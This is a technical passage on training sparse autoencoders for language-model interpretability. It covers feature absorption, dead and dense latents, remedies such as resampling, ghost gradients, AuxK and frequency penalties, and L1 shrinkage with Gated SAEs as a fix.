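Some newer papers use the same word for different failures. In *HiPACE* (2026), absorption means that an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears with a single latent for fruit and loses the differences between them. Suppose k of these children are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by a part of length α. Then absorption in this sense lowers the loss when λ is above

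α²k/(k − 1)

The formula follows if each active latent adds a penalty of λ. Using one latent instead of k reduces the penalty by (k − 1)λ, and dropping the k differences adds kα² to the squared error. With two children and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one active child, the penalty doesn't fall, so this kind of absorption never lowers the loss. In the case that Chanin et al. described, a single child is enough and absorption adds no reconstruction error.

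*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) uses "absorption" for a latent that responds to several distinct features. In the paper's main example, other latents stay dead as a result. The paper shows that training can get stuck in such a state even though a solution with a lower loss exists, so better optimisation could fix it. It would not fix absorption as Chanin et al. define it, where the dictionary with the gap has the lower loss. Tang and colleagues' analysis also cannot cover a child feature that always occurs with its parent, because it assumes that features are so sparse that hardly any two occur together.

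## Dead latents

Dead latents appeared in the synthetic tests when the dictionary was oversized or the L1 penalty was strong. Conjecture's researchers took them as a useful sign that a dictionary had more latents than there were features to learn. On this view, a latent dies because the data contain nothing more for it to represent.

They also explained why a dead latent stays dead. A latent's activation is ReLU(w · (x − c) + b), where x is the input, c is an offset subtracted from it, w is the latent's encoder direction and b is its bias. If the sum inside the ReLU is negative for every input, the activation is always zero, and a tiny change to w or b leaves it at zero. The gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows downhill, is then zero, so training no longer changes the latent.

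### Rare firing in a one-layer model

Latents also died while Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on their one-layer transformer. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on less than one token in a million.

Ideally, they wrote, every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. Instead, the firing rates often fell into two groups. In one dictionary, the first group centred on about 10⁻⁵, or one token in 100,000, and the second, which they called the ultralow density cluster, on about 10⁻⁷. Their informal impression was that almost all the latents in the first group were interpretable and almost none in the second were.

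Bricken and colleagues considered the cluster an artefact of training. More of its latents died with longer training, which suggests that many were already dying. A count of dead latents can therefore miss others that are just as useless but still fire occasionally.

The number of dead latents also seemed to depend on how the SAE was trained. It rose when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was too high, batches were too small, the data were repetitive or training went on too long. None of these changes the number of features in the language model, so the number of dead latents could not be a simple measure of spare capacity.

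### The encoder direction that useless latents share

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their paper. More than half of his latents fired on less than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

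An SAE he trained from a different random seed produced the same encoder direction, so he suspected it reflected something real in the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he trained an SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation. It begins with a latent whose decoder direction is useless:

1. The latent fires, but its contribution does not improve the reconstruction enough to justify the L1 penalty.
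2. Training makes the latent less likely to fire, by lowering its bias and shrinking its weights on the neurons that activated it.
3. A few of the language model's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracts the bias c from its input, each of these neurons gives the encoder nearly the same nonzero number every time.
4. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron lowers the latent's total by a nearly constant amount, just as a lower bias would. Training therefore strengthens these weights.
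5. Eventually the latent has almost no weight on any other neurons.

Suppose the encoder always receives −0.2 from one of these neurons. A weight of 5 on that neuron lowers a latent's total by 1 on every input. This works whatever the latent's decoder direction, so the failed latents converge on one encoder direction. That direction depends on the language model's neurons, so it also reappears with a new random seed. The failed latents' decoder directions remain effectively random because training never made them useful.

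If this is right, Nanda found a real property of the language model that isn't a feature. His second cluster may have formed because training led to another way of producing the same constant.

### How the L1 penalty kills latents

Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty kills these latents before they find a useful direction. The earlier calculation of when a new latent is worth adding shows how easily this can happen. If the reconstruction leaves an error r, a latent with decoder direction d lowers the loss by starting to fire only if

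r · d > λ/2

The earlier calculation assumed a latent that points along r. But a latent starts with a random direction, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to r.

With the settings Anthropic published in April 2024, a random direction d would rarely meet the condition. Anthropic scaled the activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, and used a λ of 5. At the start of training, r is roughly the whole activation, so r · d has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. It exceeds λ/2, or 2.5, on only about 0.6% of inputs. By the end of training, one of Anthropic's SAEs left about 16% of the variance unexplained. The standard deviation would then be about 0.4, and a random direction would almost never meet the condition.

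On the other inputs, training pushes the latent's activation towards zero. The decoder direction can improve only while the latent fires, because its gradient is proportional to the latent's activation. A latent without a useful direction early in training is therefore unlikely to gain one later. These figures are rough, since real activations are not spread evenly in all directions.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

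The first remedy was to restart dead latents. Bricken and colleagues called this resampling and did it four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of one million steps:

1. They found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead latent, they picked one of these inputs at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another was thus nine times as likely to be picked.
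4. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder directions at that input. They set the encoder weights to a fifth of the average length for live latents, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first, and set its bias to zero.

Resampling reduced the loss and produced more latents in the interpretable group. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the researchers resampled too often.

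In January 2024, Anthropic reported that the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size and could easily exceed 50% in very large SAEs, even with resampling. It proposed ghost gradients, a method that gives dead latents a gradient. The method runs the dead latents by themselves, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential's value and slope are always positive, so a gradient reaches a latent even when its pre-activation is negative. The method then scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the SAE's reconstruction error and adds a loss term for the difference between the two. Training on this term moves the dead latents towards what the live ones failed to reconstruct.

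This left very few dead latents, and often none. It roughly doubled the compute, but if half of a dictionary would otherwise be dead, the compute per live latent is about the same.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers did not know why, but one possibility is that latents benefit from help finding a direction before they die. They also reported that ghost gradients had greatly improved SAEs for one-layer models but made little difference for larger ones.

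In March, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes. By April, its researchers had stopped using resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training.

### Preventing deaths from the start

Two of the changes in the April set-up directly address the early deaths. The researchers initially gave each latent the same encoder and decoder direction, so it fires on inputs that its decoder direction can help reconstruct. Training could later separate the two directions. They also raised λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. With no penalty, a random direction meets the condition above about half the time instead of 0.6% of the time. They had not tested every change separately, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

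Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, separately compared measures to prevent dead latents. They used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Without any preventive measures, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, so the L1 penalty cannot be the only cause. A latent in a TopK SAE can die because it receives no gradient from the reconstruction unless it is among the k strongest.

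Gao and colleagues prevented most deaths by starting with matching encoder and decoder directions and adding an auxiliary loss, which they called AuxK. They treated a latent as dead if it had been silent for 10 million tokens. For each input, they took the dead latents with the highest totals, typically 512 of them, and used these to reconstruct the remaining error e. If ê is that reconstruction, the full loss is

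‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

This uses the same idea as ghost gradients but adds only about 10% to the compute. With either or both measures, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell, so latents that had died came back into use.

OpenAI then trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They compared it with an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 12 million of those latents were alive, so about 65% were dead. OpenAI's SAE had fewer than half as many latents but about 3 million more live ones.

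Gao and colleagues did not see a second group of rarely firing latents. This fits the view that the ultralow density cluster was an artefact, but AuxK may have removed such a group, because it acts on latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens.

In January 2025, Anthropic described two further measures for its JumpReLU SAEs:

- A small penalty on latents that do not fire gives them a gradient on every input where they are inactive. The researchers found this "extremely helpful" for reducing deaths.
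- They set each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on every input. In a dictionary of one million, each latent then starts by firing on 1% of inputs, a thousand times the rate of 10⁻⁵ around which Bricken and colleagues' interpretable latents centred.

They also raised the sparsity penalty gradually over all of training instead of over the first 5%. All three changes give latents more chance to learn a useful direction before the sparsity penalty stops them from activating.

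### Spare capacity or failed training

Results on GPT-2 are hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of dead latents measures a dictionary's spare capacity. Gao and colleagues changed only the training, keeping the language model and dictionary size the same, and the share of dead latents fell from as much as 90% to a small fraction, even though the number of features in GPT-2 cannot have changed. The dead latents had also made the reconstructions substantially worse, so they could have improved the reconstructions had they stayed active.

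Results from the one-layer model support the same conclusion. As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, they kept finding more latents, including rarer ones, so the 168 dead latents in the dictionary of 4,096 died even though there was more to represent. Such failures are possible in principle, since Tang and colleagues showed theoretically that training can get stuck with dead latents even when a better solution exists.

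A revived latent can lower the loss by splitting an existing feature or representing a combination of features, so it need not correspond to a feature that the dictionary had missed. A low death rate also doesn't show whether a dictionary is too large, because AuxK and Anthropic's penalty on silent latents are designed to keep latents in use and could do so even with far more latents than there are features.

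Some latents may also count as dead only because their features are very rare. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of staying silent for 10 million tokens, the cut-off that Gao and colleagues used. Anthropic had used a cut-off of 2 million tokens for ghost gradients, and the same latent has an 82% chance of staying silent for that long. Death rates from studies with different cut-offs are therefore not strictly comparable.

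### Why the synthetic tests hid the difference

Conjecture's synthetic data made it easy for latents to learn features. The activations had an average length of about 1.3 in 256 dimensions. With a λ of 0.05, within the range where recovery worked, a random direction would meet the condition for useful firing on about 38% of inputs at the start of training, compared with 0.6% under Anthropic's full penalty. Features were also much more common, with the rarest appearing in about 0.03% of samples, 30 times the rate of 10⁻⁵ in the language model.

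Under these conditions, almost every latent learned a feature if one was available. Latents died mainly when they outnumbered the features, so counting dead latents worked as a test of dictionary size. But the test depended on training going well, which the researchers could not assume for a language model.

The MMCS would have hidden failures in large dictionaries in any case. With 4,096 latents and 512 features, 3,584 latents could die without lowering the MMCS, and the score would not show whether they were surplus or had failed early.

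In the synthetic experiments, latents also died when the L1 penalty was too strong, even if the dictionary was not too large. This showed that latents could die while features remained unrepresented. Some of these deaths were correct under the training objective, because representing a feature alone can never lower the loss if λ/2 is greater than the feature's maximum strength. Conjecture's researchers treated the penalty as a second setting to tune alongside dictionary size, not as a reason to doubt what dead latents meant.

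Training probably also explains why they saw no dead latents in their largest language model dictionaries. Besides the suspected undertraining, dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents put the least pressure on the largest dictionaries to silence latents.

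## Dense latents

Some latents fire far more often than expected in a sparse dictionary. A latent's density is the share of inputs on which it fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0. With an L0 of 50 and 16,384 latents, the average density is 0.3%. A density histogram shows how many latents have each density, usually on a logarithmic scale. Most latents form a hump well below 10%, and the dense ones are at the end of a long, thin right tail. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types of SAE at an L0 of 32 and found median densities between 0.24% and 1.10%. The type with the lowest median had the most latents above 10%, so a low median does not imply few dense latents.

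Dense latents are few. In one JumpReLU dictionary of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 80 fired on more than 10% of tokens. But they can contribute much of the reconstruction, since 50 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens add 10 to the average number of active latents per token (L0).

### A signal that is nearly always present

If Conjecture's data followed the decay described earlier, the most common feature was active in only about 5% of samples. A latent that had correctly learned one feature would then not be dense, so the tests could not show what an SAE does with a signal that is nearly always present. Elhage and colleagues had studied features that were always active but did not train SAEs.

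A language model might have such a signal for how far a token is from the start of the text. Suppose its strength s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, along a direction d. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

- One latent points along d and has activation s. It fires on almost every input, and the average L1 is 0.5.
- The SAE's bias c stores the middle value, 0.5d. One latent points along d and fires when s is above 0.5, and another points along −d and fires when s is below 0.5. Each fires on half the inputs, and the average L1 is 0.25.

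A single latent and a pair of latents can both reconstruct the signal exactly, but the pair halves the L1. The best value to store in the bias is the feature's median strength, which minimises the average distance between the bias and the feature's strength. If a feature is absent from more than half the inputs, its median strength is zero and a second latent would never activate. All of Conjecture's features were absent this often.

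Dorrell also derived such pairs from the training objective by solving the case where the data vary along a single line. The two directions in each pair are opposite (antipodal).

### From the tanh penalty to TopK

In February 2024, Anthropic described SAEs trained with a different sparsity penalty, intended to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. For a latent activation f, the penalty was

(A/B) × tanh(Bf)

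where A and B are numbers the experimenter picks. For weak activations this is almost the same as an L1 penalty, but it levels off at A/B. If A and B are both 1, an activation of 0.1 costs about 0.10 under either penalty, while an activation of 3 costs 3 under L1 and just under 1 with tanh.

At the same L0, the new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance, often much more. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a larger number of high-density latents, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of inputs. Changing A, B and details of the architecture did not help.

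One explanation is that the tanh penalty hardly discourages strong activations, so a latent can be strongly active all the time with little penalty. The researchers pointed out that a large enough penalty should then have eliminated the dense latents. It did not, and they set the method aside.

Later in 2024, Anthropic compared standard SAEs with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, both of which reduce shrinkage. Gated SAEs use separate calculations for whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires.

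| Type of SAE | L0 | Latents above 0.1% density | Latents above 1% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 38 | 360 | 13 |
| Gated | 37 | 4,998 | 8 |
| TopK | 20 | 2,855 | 54 |
| TopK | 50 | 8,076 | 261 |

Anthropic's researchers wrote that Gated and TopK SAEs both had more dense latents than the standard SAE. For Gated SAEs, this is true if "dense" means active more than 0.1% of the time, but not if the threshold is 1%. The TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had about four times as many latents above the 1% threshold as the standard SAE, despite having a lower L0.

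In a TopK SAE with an L0 of 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The researchers were less worried about sparser SAEs, and a blind rating of 100 latents showed no clear difference in quality between the types of SAE. They concluded that reducing shrinkage commonly produces dense latents, but that these are harmful mainly at high L0. The researchers also concluded that they might have judged the tanh penalty too harshly.

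### Dense latents as artefacts of training

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs can learn dense latents. Both control the average number of active latents but not how that activity is distributed. Ten latents that each fire on 30% of tokens add 3 to the L0, as do 3,000 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If the ten dense latents reduce the reconstruction error more, training will favour them.

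Gao and colleagues described an extreme case in which an SAE learns the k directions along which the activations vary most and uses them on every input. This strategy becomes competitive when k approaches the number of dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. In their SAEs for that model, many dense latents appeared once k reached about 256, and especially at 512. At 512, enlarging the dictionary also improved the reconstructions much less than it did at smaller k, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret. The language model was the same throughout, so these dense latents depended on the experimenters' choice of k.

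Smith and colleagues also found that denser latents scored lower for interpretability at every L0 they tried. This is weaker evidence of an artefact, because a latent that tracks position in a paragraph could fire on texts with no subject in common and so be hard to describe.

### Training without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace its dense latents spanned, and removed that subspace from every activation. They then trained a new SAE on what remained.

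When the researchers removed the subspace of the dense latents and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents appeared. New ones should have appeared if training produced them regardless of the data. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. They got the same result with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

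This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but not that the language model uses it. The removed subspace might contain directions with unusually high variance, which training would represent densely regardless of their meaning. The comparison controlled for the number of latents removed but not for their variance. This explanation fits poorly with the Gemma Scope SAEs, where only one pair of dense latents matched the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The other dense latents had little in common with even the top five components.

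Sun and colleagues found that most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens belonged to an antipodal pair, meaning two latents with nearly opposite directions. They scored pairs by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and these pairs scored above 0.9. Two similarities of −0.95, for example, give a score of 0.90. The pattern appeared in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

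The pairs suggest that two dense latents often represent one signal. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to lower, but they may still benefit from a pair centred on a signal's usual value, because both latents can be inactive with little error when the signal is close to that value.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, reported that the dense subspace was similar across random seeds, but the individual latents were not. Dense latents also had unusually high similarity with the SAE's bias, which is expected if the bias stores the usual value of a dense signal.

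### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent in Gemma 2 2B:

| Kind | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | Steering changes what the model writes |
| Nullspace | For some, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the direction changes that uncertainty |
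| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts when the latent fires |
| Principal component | The first principal component | Similar directions |

The nullspace latents provide some of the strongest evidence for a dense signal that the model uses. They point in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next, but removing some of these directions changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. Freezing the scaling in the model's final normalisation step shrank this effect, which suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

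Context-binding latents seemed to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino, while its antipodal partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. Another language model then judged which latent's example phrases the continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore help the model keep track of the current topic, although the researchers could not rule out that they have a fixed meaning too abstract to describe.

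The evidence for most of the other kinds of dense latents is correlational. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspected that some were noisy mixtures of sparse features.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which is like an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. They found plausible meanings for six, including latents for commas and newlines. They were surprised that feature splitting had not broken these up in a dictionary of 30 million latents, and suspected that all ten had a meaningful role. They found no antipodal pairs, but there is little reason to expect them in a transcoder, because it does not have to reconstruct its own input.

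### Penalising high frequencies

Smith and colleagues had meanwhile tried to remove dense latents by adding a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of a latent's density. For a latent with density p, the penalty is proportional to

p + p²/p₀

where p₀ sets the density at which the second term becomes important. If p₀ is 10%, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays only 1% more than before, while one that fires on 30% pays four times as much.

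They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents. It largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged. Reconstructions were slightly worse than those of ordinary JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but compared well with those of TopK and Gated SAEs.

The new penalty's effect on interpretability depended on how the researchers averaged the scores. An average that counted every latent equally showed no clear pattern, but it can hide a few uninterpretable latents that are active all the time. When the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired, SAEs trained with the new penalty generally scored better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

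*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* leaves open whether this was progress, partly because the penalty might only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting a latent this way lowers the total penalty without changing L0. With p₀ at 10%, one latent that fires on 30% of tokens has a penalty of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, while three latents that divide those tokens equally have a total penalty of 0.6. A reader of the paper objected that the penalty might break up real dense subspaces and move the dictionary further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores rose.

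Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted a frequency penalty for its next public collection of SAEs, which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reported that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent with a density above 10%. If Gemma 3 has dense signals like those in Gemma 2, SAEs without dense latents must either spread these signals across rarer latents or leave them out of the reconstruction.

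### Separating signals from artefacts

SAEs can represent a real signal with arbitrary latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on ten language models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs often reconstructed this component from a group of latents that only partly pointed along it, and at most 2.6% of those latents had a match in another run.

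An L1 penalty discourages this. Two latents at 45° on either side of the component each need an activation of 0.71 to reproduce a strength of 1, for a total L1 of 1.41, while a single latent aligned with the component needs only 1. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%.

These latents need not be dense, and in the Llama models they fired almost only on the first token. But the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied also had a stable subspace and unstable individual directions. When several signals are present at the same time, SAE training only weakly favors one set of directions over another, so a dense latent may be a mixture of real signals.

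Finding the same subspace with a new seed is therefore not enough to show that a dense latent has a meaning of its own. Other tests would be more informative:

- Lower the L0. Dense latents that result from too generous a limit should disappear, while an important dense signal should remain. Sun and colleagues found that the latents aligned with the first principal component persisted across different L0s and dictionary sizes.
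- Remove the latent's direction from the language model and compare the effect with that of removing other directions of equal variance. A specific effect on the output would be evidence that the model uses the signal.
- Train another SAE with a frequency penalty. If several rarer latents together span the old dense subspace, the penalty has only divided the signal.

Synthetic data could provide reference cases for these tests. An experimenter could take sparse data, add a signal that is present in most samples, and check whether the SAE represents that signal with an antipodal pair. A second dataset could contain only rare features. Any dense latent that represents no single feature would then be an artefact, for example of an L0 that is too high.

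## Shrinkage from the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes latent activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage or feature suppression. To avoid it, researchers replaced the penalty in several of the SAE types that have many dense latents. Shrinkage surprised people who had worked with SAEs for some time, although it can be predicted with a few lines of algebra.

### A derivation with one latent

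Suppose a feature has strength x and one latent already points exactly along its direction. Only the latent's activation, a, remains to be set. The loss is

(x − a)² + λa

Its slope is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero when

a = x − λ/2

If x is smaller than λ/2, the loss is lowest at a = 0, so the latent does not activate. A reader of Conjecture's post gave the example of reconstructing the number 2 with a λ of 1. The best activation is 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while the correct activation of 2 has a loss of 2. The reader had previously thought an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction.

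The same thing happens in the worked example from the introduction, where an SAE with a λ of 0.5 reconstructed (2, 0.4) as (2, 0) at a loss of 1.16. Lowering the activation from 2 to 1.75 makes the reconstruction worse but reduces the loss to 1.10.

The L1 penalty shrinks every activation by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their strength. With a λ of 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% and a feature of strength 1 loses half. The loss doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs.

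The amount does change when active latents overlap. If two latents are active together and their directions have a cosine similarity of s, the lowest loss is where each activation is too small by

λ / (2(1 + s))

For t₁ and t₂ in the earlier example, s is −0.5, so each loses λ, twice as much as a latent alone.

Statisticians had known about this bias for decades from the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Gao and colleagues credit Tibshirani's 1996 paper, *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, with first describing the bias.

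Conjecture's researchers had cited a textbook proof that minimising L1 can recover sparse combinations of features. Such proofs usually minimise L1 only among exact reconstructions, which rules out shrinkage. An SAE's loss allows a worse reconstruction in exchange for a lower L1.

### Why the synthetic tests missed it

The SAEs that recovered Conjecture's features must have had some shrinkage too. With a λ of 0.05, the formula predicts that each activation was about 0.025 too small, or 5% of the average feature strength of 0.5. With a λ of 0.15, the highest value at which recovery worked, the shrinkage would have been 15%.

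The decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so only the activations shrank, which the MMCS does not measure. A dictionary could have had a perfect MMCS while every activation was 15% too small.

The shrinkage would have been hard to detect from the reconstruction error either. If five active features each shrink by 0.025, the squared error is about 0.003, or 0.2% of the average squared length of an activation vector. Interference would also have hidden the shrinkage in a simple dot-product reading, which it typically shifts by about 0.07.

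Interference can raise or lower a latent's activation, while shrinkage always lowers it, so a plot of latent activations against true feature strengths would have shown the bias. Conjecture's researchers had sampled those strengths themselves and so had the data for this plot, but their score didn't measure shrinkage.

### Measuring and repairing it in Pythia

Sharkey raised the problem in a comment looking back on the 2022 post. Because the L1 penalty increases with the size of activations, he expected SAEs to "systematically undershoot" the correct values. He added that people had observed this in private correspondence.

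Wright and Sharkey derived the shrinkage mathematically and measured it in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (February 2024). They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation. On average, the reconstructions were 84% to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last.

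To repair the shrinkage, they gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and trained part of the SAE further without the sparsity penalty. This resembles an established remedy for the lasso, which is to use the lasso to select the inputs and then refit the regression without the penalty. When they let the encoder change, many more latents became active, so they froze it in the versions below, and the same latents fired on the same tokens as before.

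| What further training could change | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, with the L1 penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors, decoder bias and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The gap is the increase in perplexity when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's own activations. Correcting the activations' size reduced the gap, but most of it remained.

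Wright and Sharkey also tested whether the correction followed the formula. In the layer they examined most closely, weakly active latents needed larger scaling factors, as predicted. The amount added to each activation was almost uncorrelated with the activation's strength (−0.08), which fits a constant loss of λ/2.

However, latents that fired more often needed more correction, with a correlation of 0.57 between the amount added and the logarithm of frequency. The formula for a single latent does not predict this, as it assumes little interference between features. Overlapping latents can lose different amounts, but overlap doesn't explain why frequent latents should lose more.

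In the same month, Anthropic's researchers also reported that shrinkage was probably one reason SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than they had hoped. They had tried to fix it with a tanh penalty, but this produced too many dense latents, and they found Wright and Sharkey's approach promising.

### Separating shrinkage from missing features

A reconstruction can be too short without shrinkage if the SAE is missing a feature. For example, an SAE with no latent for the second feature might reconstruct (2, 1) as (2, 0). The first activation is correct, but the reconstruction is only 89% as long as the original. Wright and Sharkey suspected that missing features partly explained why, after their repair, reconstructions in the first five layers were still only 92% to 98% as long as the originals.

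Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They calculated the number γ by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and E is the average over the data. A γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. If an SAE reconstructs 2 as 1.5, γ is 2.25/3, or 0.75. If it reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0), γ is 4/4, or 1, because scaling up the reconstruction would not reduce the error.

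### Gated autoencoders

The L1 penalty is useful for deciding which latents should fire but harmful for estimating how strongly they should. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore separated the two decisions. In a Gated SAE, each latent has an encoder direction w and calculates two totals for an activation x:

gate: w · (x − c) + b₁

strength: r × w · (x − c) + b₂

The latent fires only if the gate's total is positive, and its activation is then the strength total, with negative values set to zero. The two totals use the same direction but have separate biases, b₁ and b₂, and the scaling factor r allows them to differ in size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate and shrinks its total, but this doesn't affect the reconstruction, which uses the gate's total only to determine whether the latent fires.

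A yes-or-no decision provides no gradient, so the gate has to be trained another way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a second reconstruction that uses the gate's positive totals as activations, together with a frozen copy of the decoder. The error of this reconstruction trains the gate to detect useful features. Freezing the copy keeps the second reconstruction from changing the decoder directions, and results were worse without freezing. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

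Separate biases also prevent the shrinkage that an ordinary ReLU causes, even without an L1 penalty, when its bias is lowered to filter out interference. In an example by Neel Nanda, a latent's readings average 2 when its feature is present, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, interference produces readings that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the latent fires on every positive reading, it fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Lowering the encoder's bias by 1 reduces this to 16%, but it also subtracts 1 from every correct activation, so a reading of 2 becomes 1.

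Doubling the activations afterwards would restore the 2 but turn readings of 1.5 and 2.5 into 1 and 3. A Gated SAE can ignore readings below 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Nanda presented this as an aid to intuition and had not tested it on real activations.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard SAEs on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make up for the difference in compute. These results are from one layer of Gemma 7B, at similar values of L0:

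| Activations | Type of SAE | L0 | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Standard | 13.8 | 0.80 | 93.7% |
| | Gated | 12.3 | 1.00 | 97.1% |
| Residual stream | Standard | 27.8 | 0.88 | 97.2% |
| | Gated | 28.0 | 1.00 | 98.5% |
| MLP output | Standard | 24.5 | 0.87 | 82.7% |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Attention output | Standard | 10.8 | 0.72 | 69.0% |
| | Gated | 10.1 | 1.00 | 84.0% |

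Loss recovered is 100% if the language model predicts as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0% if it predicts no better than it does with those activations set to zero. The Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage and preserved more of the model's performance. In the residual stream, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 did about as well as a standard SAE with an L0 of 27.8.

Some standard SAEs had a γ well above 1, in one case 2.18, usually in runs where most latents were dead. Other training failures therefore also affect γ. The standard SAEs in the table are a fairer test of shrinkage because at least 79% of their latents were alive.

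Correcting the size of the activations accounts for only a small part of Gated SAEs' improvement over standard SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took standard SAEs trained on a one-layer model, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scaling factor and bias for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the performance gap. They concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better directions. If so, the L1 penalty affects which directions a dictionary learns as well as how strongly its latents fire, and rescaling a trained SAE cannot fully correct its effects.

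They also acknowledged that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 while contributing little to the reconstruction. Removing those activations after training might be a low-compute way to close some of the gap.

### TopK and JumpReLU

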